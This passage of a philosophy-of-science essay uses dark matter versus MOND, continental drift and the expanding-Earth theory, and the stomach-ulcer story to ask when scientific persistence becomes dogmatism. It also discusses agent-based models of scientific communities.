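Merritt's second example concerns the small galaxies around large ones. In simulations of the standard model, dark matter gathers into clumps called sub-haloes, and the Milky Way should have about 500 with more than ten million times the Sun's mass. Astronomers have found only a few dozen dwarf galaxies around it. Gamma-ray telescopes have also not found the radiation that dark matter particles might produce by destroying one another in the sub-haloes. Neither result is decisive. The first stars may have heated the gas and driven it out of most sub-haloes before new stars could form, and the particles may destroy one another too rarely for telescopes to detect. Merritt complains that cosmologists pick a different explanation for each range of masses.

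MOND's supporters propose another origin for the dwarfs. When large galaxies pass close to each other, gravity pulls out streams of stars and gas, and some of this debris gathers into dwarf galaxies. Dwarfs that formed this way should orbit in roughly the same plane and direction, while sub-haloes should surround a galaxy more evenly. Most of the Milky Way's satellites do lie near one plane. At least eight orbit in the same direction and one in the opposite direction. About half of the satellites of the neighbouring Andromeda galaxy also form a plane.

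This evidence gives MOND less support than the rotation speeds do. Both sides accept that debris can form dwarf galaxies, and the planes follow from how the debris moves, not from a₀. Merritt himself suggested that a rival's predictions count most when they follow from the same assumptions as F′. Astronomers had also noticed the alignment of the Milky Way's brighter satellites by 1976, seven years before Milgrom published his theory.

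The third example is friction. A galaxy that moves through dark particles pulls them into a wake behind it, and the wake's gravity slows it down. The stars in the Sagittarius dwarf galaxy have a total mass of about 10⁸ Suns, and the standard model suggests that the galaxy began with about 10¹⁰ solar masses of dark matter. If it started on a circular orbit 160,000 light years from the Milky Way's centre, friction would halve the size of the orbit in about three billion years, well within the age of the Milky Way.

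This loss of energy is too slow to measure, so astronomers calculate the orbits backwards and check whether their starting conditions are plausible. A defender of dark matter can suppose that a satellite arrived late or started farther out. Merritt cites calculations in which the brighter satellites need improbable starting conditions, and others in which a nearby group of galaxies avoids merging only if its members happened to arrive from far away at about the same time. In MOND there is no dark matter, so most of the friction is absent.

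Of the three examples, this is the closest to Brownian motion. The unseen particles in that case turned out to exist, however, while Merritt argues that the expected effect of dark matter particles is missing. His argument depends on how improbable the starting conditions are, which is hard to judge for a few systems that astronomers did not choose at random.

### Starting from MOND's anomalies

Merritt tests his conclusion by swapping the theories' roles. If MOND is T, the failure to detect dark matter is no longer an anomaly, and the standard model cannot reproduce MOND's success because it offers no way to calculate a galaxy's rotation from its visible matter. He concludes that the rule favours only MOND.

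But he swaps the theories while keeping an anomaly he chose because the standard model has trouble explaining it. Someone who starts with MOND's difficulties can reach the opposite conclusion. Galaxies in clusters move too fast for the visible matter to account for, even under MOND's formula. Merritt concedes that clusters are a problem for MOND, though he thinks dark matter explains them with only limited success. One version of MOND deals with clusters and the early universe by adding a new kind of neutrino, which, like dark matter particles, has not been detected.

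The standard model also has the independent success that the schema requires of a rival. This success comes from the cosmic microwave background, which is light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. Its temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000, in a pattern left by sound waves in the hot gas. The pressure of light pushed ordinary matter out of dense regions but would not have pushed dark matter, so the relative strengths of the waves depend on how much of each there was. Cosmologists calculated such patterns before they could measure them in detail, and the standard model now fits the measurements closely with six adjustable numbers. *Anomalies in Physical Cosmology* (2022) treats the model as a good approximation that probably needs refinement.

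Merritt points out that Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złosnik published a version of MOND in 2020 that fits the microwave background without dark matter. They got this fit by adding new fields years after the measurements. By Worrall's principle about adjusted theories, which Merritt relies on, the microwave background therefore supports the standard model much more than it supports the new version of MOND.

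Merritt also compares the two theories only where both can already make valid predictions, which he takes to be in galaxies and groups of galaxies. Feyerabend would have approved, since he expected new theories to start with a narrow range of facts. But MOND was hardly new when Merritt wrote, as it was nearly forty years old. It also does best in galaxies, so the choice of domain largely decides the result.

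### A test with pairs of stars

Wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, avoid Vanderburgh's double bind. Astronomers can estimate the stars' masses from their light, and the orbits are too small to contain a significant amount of dark matter. According to Cookson and colleagues, MOND implies that the widest pairs orbit about 20 percent faster than they would under Newton's theory. Orbital speed is proportional to the square root of the strength of gravity, so gravity would be about 1.4 times as strong.

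The difference is small. For two stars with a total of 1.4 solar masses, separated by 10,000 times the Earth–Sun distance, the Newtonian speed is about 350 metres per second, so astronomers are looking for an extra 70 metres per second. An orbit takes about a million years, so they compare many pairs at a single moment, mostly using data from the European satellite Gaia.

Cookson and colleagues found no increase in speed, and for their cleanest sample they calculated that Newtonian gravity was up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. They think contaminated samples caused the earlier reports of an effect. For example, a hidden third star can pull on one member of a pair and make the two seem to move too fast.

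Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, replied that one of the quality checks hides the effect. The check removes pairs if the ratio of their speed to the Newtonian speed is too uncertain. Wide pairs move slowly, so the same measurement error is a larger fraction of their speed, and the faster ones are the most likely to fail. When they applied the check to simulated stars that obeyed Newton's law, the remaining wide pairs seemed too slow. They added that Cookson's sample had only 61 pairs in the range where MOND matters. With about eight times as many, they found an anomaly of more than three standard deviations, and tests on other samples gave more than five.

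In a smaller data set, the result depended on the method of analysis. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026) reported an anomaly in 36 pairs of stars with motions measured in three dimensions. Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, analysed the same pairs in two ways. They found gravity to be 1.00 times its Newtonian strength when they treated the size of each orbit as a separate unknown, and 1.56 times when they calculated the distance between the stars directly from their separation on the sky. The first result agrees with Newton, but its 95 percent range runs from 0.66 to 1.54, so it doesn't exclude MOND's 1.4.

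The dispute supports proliferation whoever turns out to be right. Without Milgrom's theory, astronomers would have had little reason to look for a failure of Newton's law in these stars, so his theory, like Bohm's, led to a new test. Both sides also blame specific assumptions that others can check, as Feyerabend expected of serious researchers.

Measurements in the solar system also test MOND. Cookson and colleagues cite a conflict of 8.7 standard deviations when astronomers combine the rotation of galaxies with radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn. The conflict applies to the classical versions of MOND that modify gravity. Supporters can look for another version, much as supporters of dark matter can look for another particle.

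### Switch, adjust or persist

De Baerdemaeker and Boyd (2020), in *Jump Ship, Shift Gears, or Just Keep on Chugging*, asked when cosmologists should abandon a research programme. They considered the mismatches between simulations and surveys of small galaxies, including the missing satellites, and concluded that these do not yet justify abandoning or even modifying cold dark matter, the slow-moving kind in the standard model. They argued that cosmologists should first put more of the known physics into their simulations.

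This is good advice for Merritt's second example. Stars heat and expel gas whichever theory is right, so a simulation that models this badly is a poor test of dark matter. The astrophysicist Bullock, in *Difficulties in Simulating Known Physics as an Impediment to Dark Matter Research*, calls galaxy formation an unsolved problem. But adding this physics to a simulation also adds adjustable settings, and Merritt objects that cosmologists can tune them until the simulation matches observations. They could meet the objection by fixing the settings with one set of galaxies and predicting the properties of another. The advice is less useful for the detectors' failure to find dark matter, which better simulations of galaxies would not explain.

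Adjusting a theory can be premature too. Some recent measurements suggest that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, changes over time instead of being constant, as it is in the standard model. *Consistency of standard cosmologies* (2026) advises against revising the model yet, because swapping one plausible dataset for another can reverse the result.

Philosophers also disagree about how much MOND's successes prove. One argument is that MOND must be on the right track because it explains so much that it was not designed to explain. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) reply that this argument fails when another explanation, dark matter, is already available. Their objection weakens the case for accepting MOND, but not for working on it.

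*Why Did the Dark Matter Hypothesis Supersede Modified Gravity in the 1980s?* (2025) examines that second case and explains cosmologists' choice partly by dark matter's potential to solve problems and its compatibility with established theories. These were sensible reasons for most cosmologists to pursue dark matter. But if everyone required compatibility with established theories, nobody would develop the radical rivals that Feyerabend wanted.

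Cosmologists cannot use his rule to decide which theory to accept here, because it starts from one anomaly and each side can point to one that favours its own theory. They have to weigh all the evidence, especially what each theory predicted in advance. The standard model does better on the universe as a whole, and MOND does better on the rotation of individual galaxies. This is a reason to accept the standard model provisionally, to keep paying some people to develop MOND, and to ask dark matter theorists why the same acceleration appears in so many galaxies.

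The schema also covers only two theories, and both may be partly right. In 2015 Lasha Berezhiani and Justin Khoury proposed a kind of dark matter that becomes a superfluid (a liquid that flows without friction) inside galaxies and produces MOND-like forces there. If they are right, the xenon detectors could continue to detect nothing and Milgrom's formula could keep working in galaxies, even though dark matter exists.

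## Continental drift: how persistence differs from dogmatism

Nobody can yet say whose persistence over dark matter will prove wise, but geologists have settled a similar dispute. Alfred Wegener and a few allies defended continental drift for decades against most of their colleagues and were largely right. The Australian geologist S. Warren Carey, an early supporter of drift, later defended the mistaken idea that the Earth is growing. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell a persistent researcher from a dogmatist, and these two cases show whether anyone could have used them at the time.

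### Wegener and his critics

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and fossils of the same plants and land animals occur on both sides of the Atlantic. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, Africa, India and Australia, which makes sense if those lands lay together near the South Pole.

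Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener replied that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser rock beneath, so a land bridge, like an iceberg, could not sink. The older theory that mountains are wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth was also in trouble, because radioactive rocks produce heat. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes the geologist Reginald Daly complaining in 1921 about the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

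But Wegener could not say what moved the continents. One force he suggested pushes them towards the equator because the Earth is not a perfect sphere, but it is only about one part in two or three million of their weight. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that this force could not drive continents through solid rock, and that tidal forces strong enough to do so would have stopped the Earth's rotation within a year. Wegener admitted in 1929 that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared.

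Some critics faulted Wegener himself. In a 1922 review reprinted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, Philip Lake wrote that Wegener was "advocating a cause" and was "blind to every fact and argument that tells against it". Another critic accused him of searching the literature only for evidence that suited an idea he already held. According to Discover's *Continental Drift*, experts of the time dismissed the theory as pseudoscience. Critics therefore judged Wegener to be a dogmatist before they knew the outcome, and he turned out to be right.

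A few geologists kept working on the theory. Alexander du Toit, a South African, went to South America in 1923 with American funding to compare its rocks with those he knew at home, and in 1937 he replaced Wegener's single landmass with two. In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that radioactive heat makes the rock below the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents along. Even at mid-century, only a few scientists thought drift deserved attention, as Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*.

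### How drift won

The evidence that changed most minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal near the equator and steeper towards the poles, so the recorded angle I gives the latitude λ at which the rock formed:

tan I = 2 tan λ.

A rock magnetised at 49 degrees to the horizontal formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees. In the 1950s British physicists used such measurements to argue that India had moved thousands of kilometres north. They also found that European and American rocks gave different positions for the ancient magnetic pole, but that the positions would match if the Atlantic had once been closed. One of them, Keith Runcorn, had opposed drift but changed his mind in 1956.

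In the early 1960s Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides, a process called sea-floor spreading. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that, because the Earth's magnetic field has often reversed, the floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. In 1966 a survey in the South Pacific found strikingly symmetrical stripes. The floor there moves about 4.5 centimetres a year on each side, and the field last reversed about 780,000 years ago, so the central stripe should extend about 35 kilometres from the ridge in each direction.

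By the end of the 1960s most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, in which rigid plates carry the continents and old ocean floor sinks back into the Earth's interior (subduction). Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, is wary of presenting the change as a simple victory for evidence, since evidence is always ambiguous and experts also have to agree on what it means. That warning is fair, but the survey could have found no symmetrical stripes, so finding them gave the experts a good reason to agree.

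### Carey's growing Earth

Carey taught at the University of Tasmania and supported drift when few others did. When he fitted the continents together on a globe, he found gaps that he thought would close on a smaller globe, and in the 1950s he concluded that the Earth had expanded.

Sea-floor spreading seemed to support his idea. Nearly all of today's ocean floor is less than 200 million years old. If none had ever been destroyed, the Earth's surface 200 million years ago would have consisted of the continents alone, which make up about 40 percent of today's area. A sphere's area is proportional to the square of its radius, so the radius would have been about 63 percent of today's (√0.4 ≈ 0.63). The magnetic stripes fit this picture just as well as they fit plate tectonics, because they show that new floor forms but not what happens to the old floor. For a time around 1960 the idea also attracted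 Bruce Heezen, an American oceanographer who had helped to map the mid-ocean ridges.

The expansion theory had trouble accounting for the Earth's mass. If the Earth had once had its present mass but only 63 percent of its present radius, it would have been four times as dense as it is now, or about as dense as platinum. Otherwise, it must have gained three quarters of its mass in 200 million years, and nobody knew where that mass could have come from. Then in 1967 the seismologists Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks reported strong evidence of a slab of ocean floor sinking beneath Tonga. Heezen had given up expansion by then. Carey denied that subduction happened and defended his theory until he died in 2002. His 1988 book, subtitled *A History of Dogma in the Earth Sciences*, attributed the dogma to other people.

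Carey resembled Wegener in most of the ways that had annoyed Wegener's critics. He belonged to a small minority, argued like an advocate and had no mechanism to explain his theory. He also would not have counted as a crank by Feyerabend's test, at least at first, because he worked out his idea in detail and used current evidence. If the two men differed in how rational they were, and not only in luck, something other than these traits must explain the difference.

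### Was each theory worth working on?

Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists need different standards for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. They should accept the theory with the best record of solving problems, after subtracting its anomalies and conceptual difficulties. But they can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total is still lower. A theory that has gone from two solved problems to ten in a decade may be worth pursuing while scientists still accept one that has gone from fifty to fifty-one.

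By this standard, geologists in the 1920s could refuse to accept drift and still have good reason to work on it. At least one of them drew this distinction himself. In 1926, decades before anyone could know whether the displacement hypothesis was right, Chester Longwell wrote, in a passage Oreskes quotes, that it "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas".

Laudan's standard is less helpful for the next twenty years. Drift solved few new problems between 1930 and 1950, so its rate of progress gave du Toit little reason to continue. The rate then rose partly because physicists had built magnetometers sensitive enough to measure weakly magnetised rocks, a development drift's supporters could not have counted on. A count of solved problems also depends on how finely one divides the problems and how much weight one gives each.

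Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, look at a theory's structure rather than how fast it develops. They adapt three standards that the philosopher Laurence BonJour used to judge whether a set of beliefs is coherent: consistency, explanatory power, and inferential density, which is roughly how closely the theory's claims support one another. A theory under development will not yet fully meet these standards, so Šešelja and Straßer ask whether it has the potential to. They therefore also require a programmatic character, meaning that the theory's supporters have some plan for developing it and dealing with its open problems.

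In 2012 Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber applied an account of this kind to drift and concluded that the theory had deserved pursuit and that geologists who denied this had been irrational. Most geologists had enough evidence in 1930 to see that drift was worth pursuing, even if they didn't believe that continents move. Drift connected fossils, ancient climates and coastlines that geologists had explained separately. Du Toit had a programme of fieldwork, and Holmes had at least sketched a way to reconcile drift with physics.

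The expanding-Earth theory would have done fairly well on the same conditions in 1960. It explained why the ocean floor is young, and its supporters had ideas for testing it, although it had severe difficulty explaining the extra mass it required. A theory can deserve pursuit and still turn out to be false, so this is no objection to the conditions. The conditions are most useful if people apply them repeatedly. By the late 1970s the tests had gone badly, the theory was no nearer to explaining the extra mass, and its supporters also had to deny subduction.

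*Rationally warranted promise* weighs the costs of developing an idea against the theoretical virtues it can reasonably be expected to acquire. It requires evaluators with scientific knowledge, skill and certain moral qualities. In 1926 a specialist on southern fossils and a specialist on the strength of rocks could both have qualified and still have disagreed about continental drift, because each knew more about a different side of the balance. Fleisher (2022) points out in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that a reason to pursue a theory need not be evidence that it is true. A theory may deserve work because it is easy to test or suggests new experiments.

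According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, David Thorstad holds that epistemic norms, which concern truth and evidence, apply to belief and not to inquiry. For example, people investigate the weather to plan a picnic, and one can judge the investigation by whether it was worth the trouble. If Thorstad is right, Carey's research after 1970 may have been a poor use of time, but only his belief could have been dogmatic.

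### Commitment without belief

A researcher who works on a theory for years usually does more than treat it as worth investigating. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher describes an imaginary entomologist, Ellie, who studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie thinks they are probably right, but few people are studying the rival idea that moths use the colours to signal to one another, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts it is true, but outside work she admits she doesn't believe it.

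Fleisher calls her attitude endorsement. Within a field of research, people who endorse a theory are prepared to assert and defend it, reason from it, plan their research around it, and stay committed despite considerable contrary evidence. They must regard it as a live option and aim to promote healthy inquiry. They may endorse a theory they think is more likely false than true, though they shouldn't believe it.

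The reasons for endorsing a theory can include facts about the field, such as how few people are working on it, but not everything that would help the researcher think. If Ellie chose her theory because the laboratory that studies it is near a good sandwich shop, she might work better because she was less hungry, but she would be violating the standards of her field. To support the value of committed advocates, Fleisher cites a dispute over small human-like skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores. Some researchers thought the skeletons belonged to a new species, and others thought they were modern humans with a disease. The disagreement led both sides to seek new evidence and re-examine old assumptions.

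Holmes comes close to being a real Ellie. He had given drift its most plausible mechanism, yet in 1953 he admitted in print that he had never got rid of a prejudice against the theory and that it still struck him as fantastic. Readers could therefore see, before plate tectonics, that he kept his belief separate from his work. But Wegener and Carey both seem to have believed their theories wholeheartedly, so this trait distinguishes Holmes from both of them. Keeping belief separate from work protects well against dogmatism, but Wegener avoided dogmatism without it.

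The condition about live options excludes Carey only if it refers to what the field knows. Fleisher uses it to rule out endorsing the claim that humans are not changing the climate, because people know that claim is false. But nobody can know something without believing it, so a sincere dogmatist never knows that his own theory is false. If the condition refers to the field's knowledge, it excludes Carey and allows Wegener, since geologists could not have known that drift was false when it was true. They may well have thought they knew, however, and a judge in 1935 could not have told the difference. The condition therefore excludes Carey only with information that was unavailable when Wegener needed protection.

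Fleisher's account is more useful for judging what a committed researcher says to outsiders. He thinks laypeople and policymakers should normally defer to the experts in a field, although researchers within it should not. Carey could have met this standard by arguing for expansion at conferences while telling his students that nearly all geologists rejected it and that they should learn why.

### Looking hard only at unwelcome evidence

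Believers like Wegener and Carey face a different danger, which Kelly describes in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder, and each group became more confident of its original opinion.

One possible explanation is dogmatism. Someone who believes that capital punishment deters murder may reason that any evidence against this must be misleading, and so ignore it. Kelly shows what is wrong with this by imagining two equally reliable authorities who disagree. A dogmatist will believe whichever one he consults first and dismiss the other, so his view could depend on whose office is closer to his home.

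The people in the experiments, by contrast, paid more attention to unwelcome studies than to welcome ones, and the flaws they found were often genuine. Kelly argues that someone who finds a real flaw has a good reason to discount a study, even if they looked for it only because they disliked the result. The participants also tended to think of other explanations for unwelcome results, and a plausible alternative does weaken the support a result gives to a theory. Their fault was that they did not search the welcome studies as thoroughly.

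Kelly does not condemn everyone who does this. Scientists also spend more effort on anomalies than on results their theory already explains, and it would be odd to call that unreasonable. He thinks people can be justified in a belief that has benefited from uneven scrutiny if they don't know the scrutiny was uneven. Once they find out, they should become less confident.

Wegener predicted that astronomers would be able to measure Greenland moving away from Europe, and he thought they already had. Expeditions in 1870 and 1907 gave longitudes for north-east Greenland that differed by about 1,190 metres, or 32 metres a year. At that latitude, an error of only about ten seconds in comparing local time with Greenwich time would produce the same difference, and such an error was quite possible with the methods of 1870. Greenland actually moves away from Europe by about two centimetres a year. Wegener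 would probably have noticed the problem if a critic of drift had offered him measurements of this quality.

Lake was therefore partly right about Wegener's attitude, although wrong about drift. Anyone in the 1920s could have applied Kelly's mark by checking whether Wegener examined the Greenland figures as severely as he examined land bridges. *Stubborn fools and the arrogantly open minded* argues that intellectual arrogance means being distracted by one's ego, not being stubborn when others disagree. That may be the better definition, but it is much harder to check, because outsiders would have had to guess what was distracting Wegener.

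### How much contrary evidence should it take?

Even someone who examines all the evidence fairly has to decide how much is enough to justify giving up. Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that people committed to difficult long-term goals, such as finishing a doctorate, can reasonably require more evidence than they would without that commitment. For example, a student who hasn't yet chosen a subject may reasonably drop English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, she may require much stronger evidence before concluding that she will fail.

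Morton and Paul rely on the view that inconclusive evidence often permits more than one rational response. Within that range, a person may use a policy that protects her from giving up too early. She should still keep track of her failures and use them to adjust her plans, and if they continue, she should eventually lower her expectations sharply. Commitment also doesn't let her disregard evidence she already had. If an adult has never run a mile in under ten minutes, resolving to have a world-class running career doesn't make it rational to expect one.

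A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how limited this protection is. Suppose each failed prediction makes a theory half as likely relative to its rival, starting from even odds. An impartial observer who gives up at 10 to 1 against the theory does so after four failures, when the odds reach 16 to 1. A committed researcher who waits for 100 to 1 gives up after seven, when they reach 128 to 1. Making the threshold ten times higher therefore delays giving up by only three failures. A dogmatist never gives up, because completely explaining away each failure keeps the odds at 1 to 1.

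The account doesn't transfer perfectly to scientific theories. A student can get better at physics by working at it, which is partly why her early failures are inconclusive. Carey could improve his arguments, but his work could not change whether the Earth had expanded. Morton and Paul also think that people for whom failure would be disastrous should stay more sensitive to bad news. A professor with a secure post, as Carey was, could risk another decade on expansion more easily than a doctoral student could.

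One of expansion's own supporters had proposed a test that could have served as a threshold. In about 1960 the Hungarian geophysicist László Egyed suggested using magnetised rocks to measure the Earth's ancient radius. Take two sites of the same age on one continent, separated by a distance d along the direction of the ancient pole. Their magnetism gives the difference in latitude between them, Δλ, measured in radians, and the radius is then

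R = d/Δλ.

Two sites 2,000 kilometres apart that differ by 18 degrees of latitude on today's Earth would have differed by 28 degrees if the Earth's radius had been 63 percent of what it is now. Allan Cox and Richard Doell used this relationship in 1961 to estimate the Earth's past radius and found it close to today's. By 1978 the combined evidence from rocks up to 400 million years old put the past radius at 102 percent of today's, with an uncertainty of 2.8 percentage points.

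A supporter of expansion could object that continents might have stretched as the Earth grew, which would change d. If they stretched in exact proportion to the radius, the method would always give today's value. But then the continents would also have covered only 40 percent of the smaller Earth. The other 60 percent would have been ocean floor, which has since disappeared, and the main argument for expansion was that ocean floor does not disappear. Someone could have worked this out in 1961, without knowing how the debate would end.

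Drift had also failed a test that its founder had proposed. Later measurements in Greenland found nothing like the movement Wegener had reported, and under a strict rule his supporters might have had to abandon the theory. But Holmes's circulating rock would carry continents only a few centimetres a year, or well under a metre in a decade. A timing error of a hundredth of a second shifts a longitude in southern Greenland by about two metres, so astronomers could not have detected movement that slow. The Greenland result therefore refuted Wegener's speed but not drift. The radius test, by contrast, had an uncertainty of less than 3 percent, so it should have detected the 37 percent change that Carey's argument required.

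## Stomach ulcers: what models say about stubborn researchers

Carey's defence of the expanding Earth was poor reasoning by the end, but a field might still do better with a few people like him than with none. We can't settle this from history, because nobody can rerun a debate with more flexible researchers. Philosophers have therefore simulated groups of scientists on computers, and they often illustrate the results with the search for the cause of stomach ulcers.

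### Palmer's biopsies

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the intestine. Researchers found bacteria in stomach ulcers in 1875, and at about the same time others began to blame excess acid. In the usual account, summarised in Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, scientists investigated both hypotheses until 1954 without a decisive result for either. Then the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported finding no bacteria. On this account, most researchers concluded that bacteria could not live in the human stomach, and they investigated the acid hypothesis for the next few decades.

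Palmer had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw such bacteria in a patient's stomach. He and Barry Marshall argued that the bacteria caused ulcers, but few colleagues believed them. Marshall then drank a culture of them and developed an inflamed stomach. Other researchers eventually confirmed that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of peptic ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

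Philosophers took an interest in the case because, on the usual account, nobody behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and seemed careful, so anyone who read it had a good reason to work on acid. But once they all did, no one was left to find the study's mistake.

### Dividing twenty researchers

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a group may do best if some of its members work on the less promising theory. An invented example shows why. Suppose that twenty researchers can try two approaches to a problem, A and B. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is

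0.8(1 − e^(−n/5)) for A and 0.5(1 − e^(−n/5)) for B.

Each extra person adds less than the one before. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the group's chance of solving the problem depends on how it divides the work.

| Researchers on A and B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
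| 13 and 7 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

The best split is 13 to 7. But A is more likely to succeed in every row, so twenty researchers who each choose the more promising approach will all work on A.

Kitcher thought ambition could correct this. Suppose the researchers on a successful approach share one unit of credit equally. When everyone works on A, each can expect about 0.04 units, while someone who moved to B alone could expect 0.09. Researchers therefore have a reason to move until the split is 13 to 7, when nobody gains by switching. With other numbers, ambition might not produce the best split, but it would still draw some people away from a crowded approach.

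These researchers don't have to be stubborn, or even disagree about the evidence. But they all know how promising each approach is. Ulcer researchers had to learn this from their own work and their colleagues' reports, and those reports could mislead them.

### How Zollman's model works

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to introduce a model of scientists in this position. He adapted the model from work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal on the bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

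1. Each simulated scientist can use treatment A, which works in 50 percent of cases, or treatment B, which works in 49.9 percent. The scientists don't know these rates.
2. For each treatment, the program gives every scientist two random numbers between 0 and 4, called α and β. They act like remembered successes and failures, so the scientist expects the treatment to work in a fraction α/(α + β) of cases.
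3. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment they expect to work better, and tries it 1,000 times.
4. If it works s times, the scientist adds s to α and 1,000 − s to β. Scientists also add the results of their neighbours, the colleagues whose work they see.
5. After 10,000 rounds, the modeller checks whether everyone has settled on A.

The treatments differ by one success in a thousand, but chance typically shifts a batch's result by about 16 successes. When one batch of each is compared, B therefore comes out ahead almost half the time.

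Suppose an unlucky early batch of A has only 470 successes. A scientist who sees it and has little other evidence will expect A to work in about 47 percent of cases, and will probably switch to B, which still works in nearly 50 percent. If everyone switches, there will be no new results from A to correct the mistake.

A group can get stuck like this only because its evidence depends on what its members choose to work on. Zollman connected this with Feyerabend's attack on the autonomy principle. In the model, however, considering the neglected theory isn't enough, and somebody has to keep working on it.

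### Fewer links or firmer beliefs

Zollman compared three networks for sharing results. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central scientist who exchanges results with everyone, and in a complete network all scientists see each other's results. Scientists in the ring found the better treatment most often, and those in the complete network least often. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six scientists, and networks with more links were less reliable on average.

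The ring does better because an unlucky batch reaches only three people, the scientist who produced it and two neighbours. The rest can keep using A, and their later results may bring the others back to it. But good results also spread slowly, so the ring takes longer to agree.

Stubborn starting beliefs can protect a group in a similar way. A scientist who starts with α = β = 2 expects A to work in half of all cases, and so does one who starts with α = β = 3,500. After the unlucky batch of 470, their expectations become

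(2 + 470)/(4 + 1,000) ≈ 0.470 and (3,500 + 470)/(7,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.496.

The second scientist has barely moved and is much more likely to go on using A.

Zollman tested this with groups of seven, drawing the starting numbers from increasingly wide ranges. When the numbers could be as high as 1,000, the ring was still the most reliable. When the limit was about 3,000, the three networks were similarly reliable. At the highest limits the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best. Its members no longer gave up A after a few bad results, and they saw enough evidence to change their minds eventually.

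The ring did worse at these values because its members were both stubborn and poorly informed. Many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. He concluded that a group needs transient diversity, a spread of effort over rival theories that lasts long enough to test them and then ends. He suggested that ulcer science might have gone better if fewer people had read Palmer's study or if more of them had refused to believe it. With both conditions together, researchers might still disagree.

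Feyerabend wanted a more lasting variety of theories, and in 1965 he denied that this variety is a preliminary stage that will end with the one true theory. The model can't be used to decide between the two views, because it contains only two treatments, whose success rates never change. A group that has found the better treatment has nothing left to learn, whereas scientists who have chosen between two theories may still need a third.

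### A narrow effect

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard. They fixed the worse treatment's success rate at 50 percent and varied the better one's. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000, the ring was more reliable than the complete network by less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked in 51 percent of cases. The ring's advantage disappeared when that rate was 52.5 percent or more.

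By a rough calculation, scientists need about two million trials of each treatment to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points with reasonable confidence, but only about 3,200 to detect a difference of 2.5 points. Four scientists can complete those 3,200 in one round, so one unlucky batch has little chance of misleading the group for long.

Larger groups also have less to gain. With 100 scientists and the original tiny difference, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network only 20, so the group would take about a hundred times as long to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1 percent of runs.

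These results make ulcers a poor example of the effect. Ulcers often return after patients stop taking acid-reducing drugs, but rarely do so once antibiotics have eliminated the bacteria. That difference is far larger than 2.5 percentage points. Researchers who tested both treatments properly should therefore have found the better one, however widely they shared their results, but hardly anyone was testing antibiotics.

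Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that Zollman's result would lead to the strange advice that scientists should see fewer of each other's results when good data are scarce. A group can avoid settling too early and still let everyone use all the evidence if its members are more stubborn, sometimes try the treatment they think is worse, or demand more data before they give up a theory.

Groups needed transient diversity in every model that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, but the best way to produce it is less certain. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed Zollman's assumptions about what counts as success, how scientists interact and how they choose a theory, and found that the effect of communication depends heavily on the context. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2017) used another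 kind of model and found that differences in how scientists learn help a group only if its problems are difficult enough.

Scientists may not need to be stubborn. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. If everyone copies the best solution, they soon all have the same one and may miss a better one.

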